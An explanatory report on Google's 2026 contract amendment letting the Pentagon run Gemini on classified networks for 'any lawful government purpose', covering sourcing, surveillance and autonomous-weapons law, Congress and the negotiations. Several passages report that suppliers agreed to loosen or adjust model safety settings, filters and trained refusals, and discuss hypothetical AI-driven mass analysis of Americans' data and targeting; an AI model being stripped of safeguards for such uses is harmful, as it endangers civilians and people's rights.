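# Google's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work

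## What Google and the Pentagon signed, and how it became known

On 27 April 2026 Google and the US Department of Defense amended an existing contract to let the department run Gemini, Google's family of AI models, on its classified networks. Gemini models answer written questions, draft and summarise documents, write software and interpret images and video. The department already had Gemini for unclassified work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, an internal portal for generative AI, with Gemini as the first model available. Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) reported that Google described the uses as onboarding staff, automating administrative tasks and speeding up contract paperwork.

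The April amendment extended the use of the same models to classified work. According to press reports, its central term allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Neither side has published the contract, so public knowledge of it comes from a few company statements, one Pentagon press release and many unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### The parties and the networks

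The seller is Google Public Sector, the Google subsidiary in Reston, Virginia, that deals with government customers. The buyer under the original contract is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. Its parent department, called "the Pentagon" here, currently goes by two names. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 rebranding it the Department of War, but only Congress can change its legal name, the Department of Defense (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

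A classified network is a government computer network that holds secret or top secret information and is cut off from the public internet. Military staff use such networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, among other things, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Those uses largely explain why this amendment drew attention, whereas people had mostly regarded the GenAI.mil launch as a release of office software.

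Putting a commercial model on a classified network takes engineering work. Customers normally use a model over the internet while it runs in the supplier's own data centres, which a classified network does not allow. Defense One (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a Washington audience in May that the job "is not just putting your software on a public cloud and having it work". He also said he could not simply have switched on a few more models when he wanted them.

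The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an Impact Level according to the sensitivity of the data it may hold. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, and OpenAI's and xAI's models had to clear it to join Gemini on GenAI.mil. Level 6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

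Google's cloud was authorised for classified work well before April 2026. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, wrote that the company's "air-gapped" cloud, built to run with no outside connection, had recently received Level 6 authorisation and already held a Top Secret one. Those approvals covered the hosting platform but did not settle what the Pentagon could do with a Gemini model running on it, which was the subject of the April negotiation.

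### The contract of July 2025

The Pentagon announced its original AI contract with Google on 14 July 2025. The award notice in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes a $200 million "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", number HQ0883-25-9-0013. Other transaction agreements are flexible federal contracts, often for prototypes, that are exempt from many standard procurement rules. Google's, for instance, is exempt from federal cost accounting standards and needs no subcontracting plan. The Pentagon increasingly uses such agreements to speed up buying, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

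The $200 million reported in headlines is a ceiling on what Google could earn under the contract. The Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998 at signing, about one percent of that. The public record does not show how much Google has earned since.

The same notice lists awards to Anthropic and to a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase on the same terms as Google's, with the same amount obligated. CDAO (2025) named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the companies receiving awards, each with a $200 million ceiling. The awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task instead of answering one question. The award notice called for prototypes "across warfighting and enterprise domains", so the 2025 contract was meant for military as well as office work from the start.

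The agreement has two recorded end dates. In the award notice, the Pentagon estimated completion in July 2026, less than three months after the classified amendment. The procurement database entry for the same agreement, HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* (2025), gives a term of 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027. The extra year was not an extension that came with the classified deal, since the entry was last modified on 15 August 2025, eight months before the amendment. HigherGov (2025) also lists a two-year term for AIQ Phase's award, which has the same July 2026 estimate. The earlier date was probably a target for finishing the prototype and the later one the end of the legal agreement, though neither party has explained the difference.

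Neither Google nor the Pentagon appears to have announced an extension or replacement since. Vincent reported that Gemini was still on GenAI.mil at the end of August 2026. This is consistent with the contract still being in force but does not prove it, because the Pentagon could be paying for the service another way.

It is also slightly uncertain which contract the two sides amended. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identifies it as the $200 million agreement from 2025, but Google's spokesperson, as quoted in the press, referred only to the company's contract with the Pentagon, and Google has more than one. A separate order, listed in HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-W519TC25FA214*, buys Google cloud services at several Impact Levels, including Level 6. The 2025 agreement is much more likely to be the one amended, because it was entirely about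 frontier AI.

### From the first report to the announcement

The timing owes a lot to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was, by Michael's account, the one model the Pentagon relied on. Anthropic had refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and early in 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The Pentagon then had to move its classified work to other suppliers while Anthropic fought the designation in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael put the move at about 90 percent complete in September.

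Google's part in this became known on 16 April, when The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that Google and the Pentagon were negotiating over Gemini in classified settings. Two people with direct knowledge of the talks described them to its reporter, Erin Woo, but only one described the terms under discussion. Neither Alphabet, Google's parent company, nor the Pentagon responded when Reuters asked for comment that day (Kachwala, 2026, *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports*).

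Google and the Pentagon signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to one person familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) is the only original source for that time. The same day, more than 560 Google employees published an open letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The Pentagon also posted that day that it was adding two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, to its AI portal, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). That was a routine upgrade, separate from the classified deal.

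The Information broke the news of the signing on Tuesday 28 April, hours after the employees' letter appeared, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. At first, Reuters could not verify the report, as Shah (2026) noted in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*. By early afternoon in Washington, a Google spokesperson had given the press a statement and an official in Michael's office had confirmed part of the wording, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). By late afternoon, a Pentagon official had confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg and a Google spokesperson had confirmed that the company had amended its contract, though the Pentagon's press office declined to comment to Reuters.

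The first Pentagon official to speak about the agreement under his own name was Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, in an interview with CNBC. Accounts date the interview to either 28 or 29 April; AI Law Wiki's *News-Pentagon-AI-Chief-Google-2026* (2026) gives the 28th, which fits the other confirmations that day. Stanley said that the Pentagon was working with Google and that relying too heavily on one vendor was "never a good thing". Some headlines suggested he had confirmed more, but according to TechRadar's summary, the statement that Gemini would go into classified projects came from a source CNBC did not name.

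On Friday 1 May, the Pentagon publicly confirmed the classified part. It announced in *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* that it had reached agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, "for lawful operational use". The morning version named seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection (a newer startup backed by NVIDIA), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later.

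Not all eight of the Pentagon's agreements were final. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details. The spokesperson did not say which companies were in which group, but Google was presumably already on contract, since it had told Bloomberg three days earlier that it had amended its contract.

### Who stands behind which term

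So there is no serious doubt that the agreement exists or that it covers classified work. Its contents are another matter.

| Reported term | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may deploy Google's AI on classified networks | The Pentagon, in its 1 May announcement; Google, in statements to the press |
| Google provides access through an API, the channel by which other software sends requests to a model | Google's spokesperson, to Bloomberg and Reuters |
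| The contract has "lawful use" language of some kind | An unnamed official in Michael's office, to the Washington Examiner |
| The exact words are "any lawful government purpose" | One unnamed person, to The Information |
| Gemini "should not be used" for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control" | The same person |
| Google has no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions | The same person |
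| Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks | The same person |

The lawful-purpose phrase is the best supported of the terms that come from unnamed sources. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) had its own source for "all lawful use". GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* summarises another press report, which attributes "any lawful governmental purpose" to several people with knowledge of the deal. The wording varies slightly ("government", "governmental", "all lawful use"), as one would expect when people recall or paraphrase the same term, so outsiders can't rely on the exact words.

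The last three rows of the table have weaker support than the volume of coverage suggests. Dozens of articles repeat them, but nearly all of those articles trace back to the same report. The Washington Examiner, for example, states the line about the veto as fact, but the official it spoke to confirmed only the "lawful use" language. The source's identity is also unclear. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* says the person is inside Google, while Reuters says only "a person familiar with the matter".

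Still, there are decent reasons to believe the reported sentence on surveillance and weapons is close to the contract's wording. The Information quoted it at length, which suggests that somebody was reading from a document. It also resembles what the same outlet reported on 16 April about Google's requests in the talks, although the source may have been the same person both times. Google told reporters on 28 April that it still held to a "consensus" against using AI for autonomous weaponry or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight", which nearly matches the reported clause but omits the words "and control". But Google was describing its own position and did not say that the contract contains the clause.

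Google has not publicly confirmed the other two terms, that it gave up the right to veto particular government uses of its product and that it must help change the safety settings when asked. Both are plausible given what the Pentagon was demanding from every supplier at the time. Michael said in May that the eight companies had promised to let the Pentagon use their tools "for all lawful use cases", and a supplier's veto would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But this is an inference from the Pentagon's general policy, not evidence of what Google signed.

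The full details of the contract are classified, according to Engadget's account of The Information's report. In its announcements on 1 May, the Pentagon did not say when the models would become available on classified networks or how much, if anything, the companies would receive. The public also does not know how long the amended terms last, or whether the contract defines "appropriate" oversight outside the quoted sentence.

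Lawsuits may still make some of this public. The Intercept sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on what The Intercept obtained in September.

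## What "any lawful government purpose" allows

The lawful-purpose phrase follows an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave in the Pentagon's AI strategy, issued as a memo on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Google signed about ten weeks before that deadline.

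An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a product for anything the law allows. Government agencies have to obey the law whatever their contracts say, so the word "lawful" adds no new restriction. The clause mainly limits what the supplier can prohibit. AI companies usually attach a usage policy to their models that forbids certain uses, including some legal ones. Once a company accepts an any-lawful-use clause, the policy's bans on legal uses no longer bind the government unless the two sides agree to them elsewhere.

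Besides addressing contract wording, Hegseth's order said the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, reads this in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) as covering the safeguards that suppliers build into the models themselves, such as trained refusals. If she is right, the Pentagon does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful military request because of its maker's safety policy. Defense One (2026) concluded from the contract language that military AI has to meet only the legal standard that already governs the use of force in general.

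Much of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under Emil Michael's research and engineering office, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress has not written into law. That could be a large power, because most of the specific American rules on military AI are of this kind.

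### What counts as lawful, and who decides

"Lawful" covers several kinds of rules, which different people can change. The Pentagon cannot change the Constitution, acts of Congress or treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, which contain much of the law of war. The president can amend an executive order at any time, and Hegseth can rewrite a Pentagon directive, which is an internal instruction to the armed forces. It isn't clear whether a use of Gemini that broke only a directive would count as unlawful under Google's contract, because the public doesn't know whether the contract mentions Pentagon policy.

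Government lawyers usually settle what the law permits. Military lawyers advise commanders, the Pentagon's general counsel sits above them, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives opinions that the executive branch treats as binding. Suppliers have no role in that process. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said an AI tool's human operator and the chain of command are responsible for its lawful use.

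Google could disagree with the government's lawyers, but probably only afterwards. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects normally has to keep performing while it pursues a claim. If it wins, it usually gets money, months or years later. Google's 2025 contract is an other transaction agreement, which the statute on contract disputes does not cover, so Google has whatever dispute rights it negotiated, which could be better or worse than usual. Either way, Tillipman writes, the government would be "the first and often only interpreter in the moment".

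Executive branch lawyers have stretched the law a long way before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel decided that President George W. Bush had inherent constitutional power to collect phone records and internet metadata, including those of Americans, in bulk without warrants. *All Lawful Use* recounts this history; it is a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who are not lawyers but consulted an expert in national security law. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme. The government later moved it under statute and court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. Before those changes, a supplier that had promised to support "any lawful use" would have had little basis for objecting, because the government's own lawyers had approved the programme.

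The law can also change after signing. The reported phrase in Google's contract has no date attached, so it would normally refer to the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contract fixes certain laws and policies as they stood at signing, but the expert whom Astral Codex Ten consulted considered that reading highly unusual. No report suggests that Google obtained anything similar. So the range of uses Google permitted in April can widen or narrow without Google agreeing to anything new.

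Some of the rules changed less than six weeks later. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and withdrew the guidance that went with it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The Constitution still limits such tracking.

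### Surveillance of Americans

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so the government usually needs a warrant to read someone's messages or search their home. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, intelligence agencies generally need an order from a special court to wiretap a person inside the United States. These rules are fairly strict when the government targets a particular American, but much looser about Americans' data that it collects while spying on somebody else.

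Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an undersea cable. The government may tap it to look for al-Qaeda's communications and keep any data on millions of Americans that it "incidentally" obtains. It may then search that data for a particular person, but it may not trawl through everyone's at once. The post says officials also use words more narrowly than the public does, calling the building of such a database "gathering" and reserving "collecting" for querying it. That is how a Director of National Intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans.

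Much intelligence work, particularly collection abroad, falls outside FISA. The main rules for it come from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about Americans only for certain purposes and under procedures the attorney general approves. It does not require court approval, and a president can amend it without Congress.

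Buying data avoids most of this. Data brokers sell records of where phones have been, what people browse and what they buy, much of it gathered through apps and advertising. An agency that buys these records does not need an order from the FISA court, because it has not wiretapped anyone. The Pentagon's manual for carrying out Executive Order 12333 counts information that the public can buy as publicly available. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the government can do whatever it wants with purchased data, apart from certain phone location records. That is a little too sweeping, since other laws still restrict what the military may do at home, including a general ban on using troops as police, but the post seems about right on analyzing the data.

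These rules matter for Google's contract because the NSA and several other intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon. The reported wording also refers to "government" purposes, which are broader than military ones, though the Pentagon's own phrase on 1 May was "lawful operational use".

In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats this as one sign of a more careful administration. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), describes the assurances on civil liberties as "lip service". EPIC's view is more accurate, because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance, and the instruction does not restrict a programme that government lawyers have cleared and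 the right official has authorised. The memorandum also ends with a standard disclaimer that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

### Autonomous weapons

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The detailed rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, a definition the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test them, and its lawyers must review them. People who order or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties and the rules of engagement, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

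The directive doesn't ban weapons that fire without a human decision, though people sometimes think it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text doesn't require one. If every weapon had to wait for a person before each attack, none could meet the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

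"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning either. The US government has called it a flexible term that can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The organisation that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Policy can even determine which category a weapon belongs to. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine tells troops to use them that way. A change of policy would make those weapons autonomous without any new hardware.

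A rewrite of the directive is overdue. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", citing better technology, new threats and lessons from the war in Iran. At the same hearing Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had expected. The administration was asking to raise the budget of the Pentagon group that develops autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. In NSPM-11 Trump then gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version. Hegseth does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

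Nobody outside the government knows what the new version will permit, and reactions to the prospect differ. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask, among other things, whether the group developing these weapons had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work reliably.

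International law adds only general limits. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, so whoever uses them must, for example, distinguish fighters from civilians. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though a growing number of governments and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Science Diplomat reported that states meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules, after 13 years of discussion. They gave experts two years to produce a text and left open whether it will be legally binding.

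### Three hard cases

Suppose the Pentagon buys a year of location records from millions of American phones and has Gemini work out who meets whom. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The government had demanded the records in that case, and the court did not address records the government buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for purchased data. A court might disagree, but someone would first have to find out about the programme and show that it had affected them, which is hard when the work happens on a classified network.

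On the government's reading, the purchase and the analysis are probably lawful. Choosing people because of their politics would raise a separate First Amendment problem, though government lawyers might accept a different stated purpose, such as protecting military bases. Americans have been protected from this kind of analysis mostly by the labour it used to take. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI removes that protection, because a model can read every message in a large database and could, for example, score each citizen's presumed loyalty. The lawful-purpose phrase alone would not stop the Pentagon from using Gemini for this. Google would have to rely on the separate surveillance and weapons clause, if the contract contains it.

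The boat strikes are a harder test, because people disagree about whether they were legal. From September 2025, American forces attacked boats off Venezuela that the administration said were carrying drugs, and killed most of the people aboard. The administration said the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make the crews lawful targets. The Office of Legal Counsel supported that view in an opinion it did not publish at the time. Many specialists in the law of war replied that drug smuggling is a crime rather than an armed attack, so killing suspects who pose no immediate threat is unlawful.

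No public evidence links Gemini to the strikes, which began months before the classified agreement. But if the Pentagon wanted Gemini's help with a similar operation now, it would treat the purpose as lawful, and the phrase "any lawful government purpose" gives Google no way to test that view beforehand. Even Congress had to threaten part of Hegseth's travel budget to obtain unedited video of the strikes, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A supplier trying to judge a strike's legality for itself would know much less than the congressional committees did.

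The phrase is most reasonable when applied to automated missile defence. A ship's crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, so navies have long used systems that can detect, select and shoot down threats without waiting for a person. These systems meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, and they are lawful and widely accepted. Even Astral Codex Ten, which criticises the any-lawful-use standard, calls some of them clearly appropriate. Directive 3000.09 exempts many of these systems from its extra senior review, provided that a human supervises them and they attack objects rather than people.

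A flat ban on autonomous weapons would therefore forbid something that almost nobody objects to. Simple limits can also be too broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that operators have time to think before they approve an AI weapon's attack, Axios reported. Missile defences would presumably need an exemption. A general-purpose model such as Gemini, which other software reaches over a network, would be a poor choice for shooting down missiles in any case. It might suit slower tasks better, and could steer a weapon from a data centre much as a human pilot steers a drone from a distance.

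### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument for the clause begins with the point that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Google. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 describes a chain of command running from the American people through the president to the soldier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this and has said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. This is a strong argument against letting a company choose which missions to support.

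It works less well as an argument for "any lawful use", because Congress has had little to do with the rules in question. As the location and boat cases suggest, the clause lets lawyers who work for the president set the limits. Tillipman objects that rules about surveillance and lethal targeting are ending up in private contracts, which bind only the parties and get none of the public debate that a statute does. Her objection also applies to Anthropic's approach, because a company's red lines have no more democratic backing than a Pentagon directive and the company can drop them just as easily.

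A defender of the companies could reply that declining to sell something is not the same as governing. Suppliers have long negotiated limits on how the government uses their products, and how far they can go depends on the type of contract and what each side agrees to, according to *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (Tillipman, 2026). The reply would be weaker if only a few companies made capable models and all of them refused the same uses, since their refusals would then work rather like a law. That wasn't the Pentagon's situation in 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies on 1 May.

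The Pentagon also assumes that existing law already sets roughly the right limits. That is fair for some uses, since a warrant requirement applies whether a person or a machine reads the letters, but the assumption is out of date for others. The rules on purchased data made more sense when analysing it took many clerks, and the main rule on autonomous weapons depends on a word that the Pentagon defines for itself. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, told NOTUS that she does not think the law is keeping up with AI. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, gave a reason to be wary of detailed fixes, saying that new technology can make any policy obsolete within six months.

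Another argument, a practical one, is that commanders need tools they can count on. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The worry is reasonable, because a supplier that switched off a model during an operation could get people killed. But a contract could rule out sudden withdrawal and still list forbidden uses. A commander who knows in advance that a model is off limits for some task can plan around it. The Pentagon's best answer is that such lists are rarely clear. If a contract forbids "mass surveillance", somebody has to decide during an operation whether a particular search counts, and the Pentagon does not want to wait for a company's opinion.

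In the same memorandum, Trump also directed agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, and he limited any exception to one year. Klare sees this as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. Google had already signed by then, but a company that tried to reopen its terms now would risk losing its contracts.

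### What Congress has done

So far Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. The Institute for Law & AI also highlights a provision on waivers for such weapons. Neither summary describes a ban on any use of AI. When Google signed in April, Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI, Axios reported.

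In June, several Democrats introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. The most successful came from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee included much of their text in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, but also writes several rules into law.

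Under the committee's text, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would maintain a database of failures and near misses. Nobody could use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The text would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS. That would write into law something close to the rule that disappeared with the Biden guidance.

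The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09. It lists features that a weapon must have but does not explain how much judgment a person must exercise. It omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The draft would also give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

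The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version in early June, after a debate that Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) called politically charged. That version has much less on AI. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the substance to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In early December lawmakers were still working out the final bill's contents, so none of the Senate's AI limits is law yet.

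If the Senate's limits became law, they would apply to Google's contract without renegotiation, because a use that Congress forbids is not a lawful government purpose. Horowitz, who isn't especially worried about the new directive, told NOTUS that a law securing the human role in decisions to use force is a good example of where Congress could make a difference.

The Pentagon is moving ahead on autonomous weapons in general without waiting for Congress. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together by October 2027, and setting up such a command requires legislation. The two officials in charge of the project wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

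## What Google asked for in the negotiations

Before the classified talks became public, Google had already accepted "all lawful" use of Gemini on unclassified systems in a November 2025 agreement, according to The Information's reporting as summarised in DIGITIMES Asia's *Google reportedly in talks with Pentagon over classified use of Gemini*. The wording seemed to matter little at that stage. "People are going to use this thing to make their PowerPoint slides", a source said in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), which also reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified work. The classified talks were about extending this permission to the networks where the military plans operations and chooses targets.

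Google's spokesperson later called the April deal an extension of the November agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The November agreement may have amended the $200 million contract of July 2025. Biddle found that the Pentagon added work to its 2025 AI contracts while they were under way, but neither side has published the November terms.

### The talks before April

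In mid-February, Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google, OpenAI and xAI to add theirs. Officials told Axios that they would not compromise on "all lawful use". A senior administration official was confident that Google and OpenAI would accept it, but people familiar with the companies thought this was far from settled and said executives at both shared some of Anthropic's worries. Google declined to comment.

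xAI signed first. The New York Times then reported that Google was "close" to a deal and OpenAI was not, though a defence official disputed this in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), saying that talks with both were continuing. As it turned out, OpenAI signed four days later and Google took another two months.

On 10 March, Emil Michael said publicly that the Pentagon was about to give its workforce Gemini agents for routine jobs. "We're starting with unclassified because that's where most of the users are", he said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), with classified and top secret networks to follow. Hegseth's January memo had called for GenAI.mil to offer leading models "at all classification levels", according to the Department of War text. So even before it broke with Anthropic, the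 Pentagon wanted several models on classified networks, and the break made that more urgent.

### Why some officials distrusted Google

The day before Michael's interview appeared, a group of AI researchers at Google and OpenAI asked a federal court in San Francisco to accept a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They acted in their personal capacities, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026). Dean, the best-known signer, was also a leader of the Gemini project. Google itself did not file a brief, although Microsoft did.

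Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, helped gather the signatures. He campaigned inside the company against a deal and resigned after Google signed one. By his count, 18 of the signers worked at DeepMind. He summarises their message as an expert opinion from employees of Anthropic's competitors that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate.

On 18 March The New York Times reported that the brief had made some officials warier of Google. Two people familiar with the talks said some at the Pentagon were already reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protested. A former official told the paper that the brief had reminded decision makers of those protests, and that some in the administration worried Google would agree to broad use of its AI and then withdraw again.

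That worry was reasonable, because the Pentagon was already replacing one supplier and would not have wanted to replace a second. Dean had also written publicly in February that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Turner thinks the brief helped make the Pentagon hesitate, and he may be right, but the evidence is mostly one former official's account. The Pentagon was expanding Google's unclassified work during the same weeks.

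There is no sign that Google's hesitation got it better terms. It could even have led to worse ones, since a buyer who expects a supplier to have second thoughts has more reason to refuse it a veto. This is speculation, though, and the Pentagon was demanding similar freedom from everyone.

### The April proposal

On 16 April, The Information published the first account of what Google wanted, based on one person's description of the terms. The person said the two sides were discussing "all lawful uses", but Google had also proposed language to prevent the use of its AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons ("including targeting") without "appropriate" human oversight and control.

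It is unclear whether Google offered this as a binding limit. The Information quoted only the word "appropriate". It chose the word "prevent" itself, and may have been describing what Google hoped the language would achieve. The report is consistent with a draft saying the Pentagon "shall not" use Gemini in these ways or one saying it "should not".

The main reason to think Google meant the language to be binding is that it would otherwise add little. Some mass surveillance and some autonomous weapons are lawful, so a company that accepts all lawful uses but wants to rule these out needs an enforceable exception. On the other hand, the report mentioned no right to inspect how the Pentagon used Gemini or to suspend service if the Pentagon broke the terms. Google also knew the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic over firm limits on the same two subjects.

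In late February, the Pentagon offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Anthropic turned the offer down because it thought the Pentagon could still set the restrictions aside. The Pentagon was therefore probably willing to offer soft wording to any company that would accept it. By April, Google was most likely proposing either wording of that kind or something firmer that it was ready to soften.

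Some accounts made the proposal sound stronger than it was. Host (2026) wrote in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* that the language would keep Gemini out of autonomous weapons "without a human in the loop". That phrase usually means a person has to approve each attack, which the proposal's "appropriate" oversight does not necessarily require.

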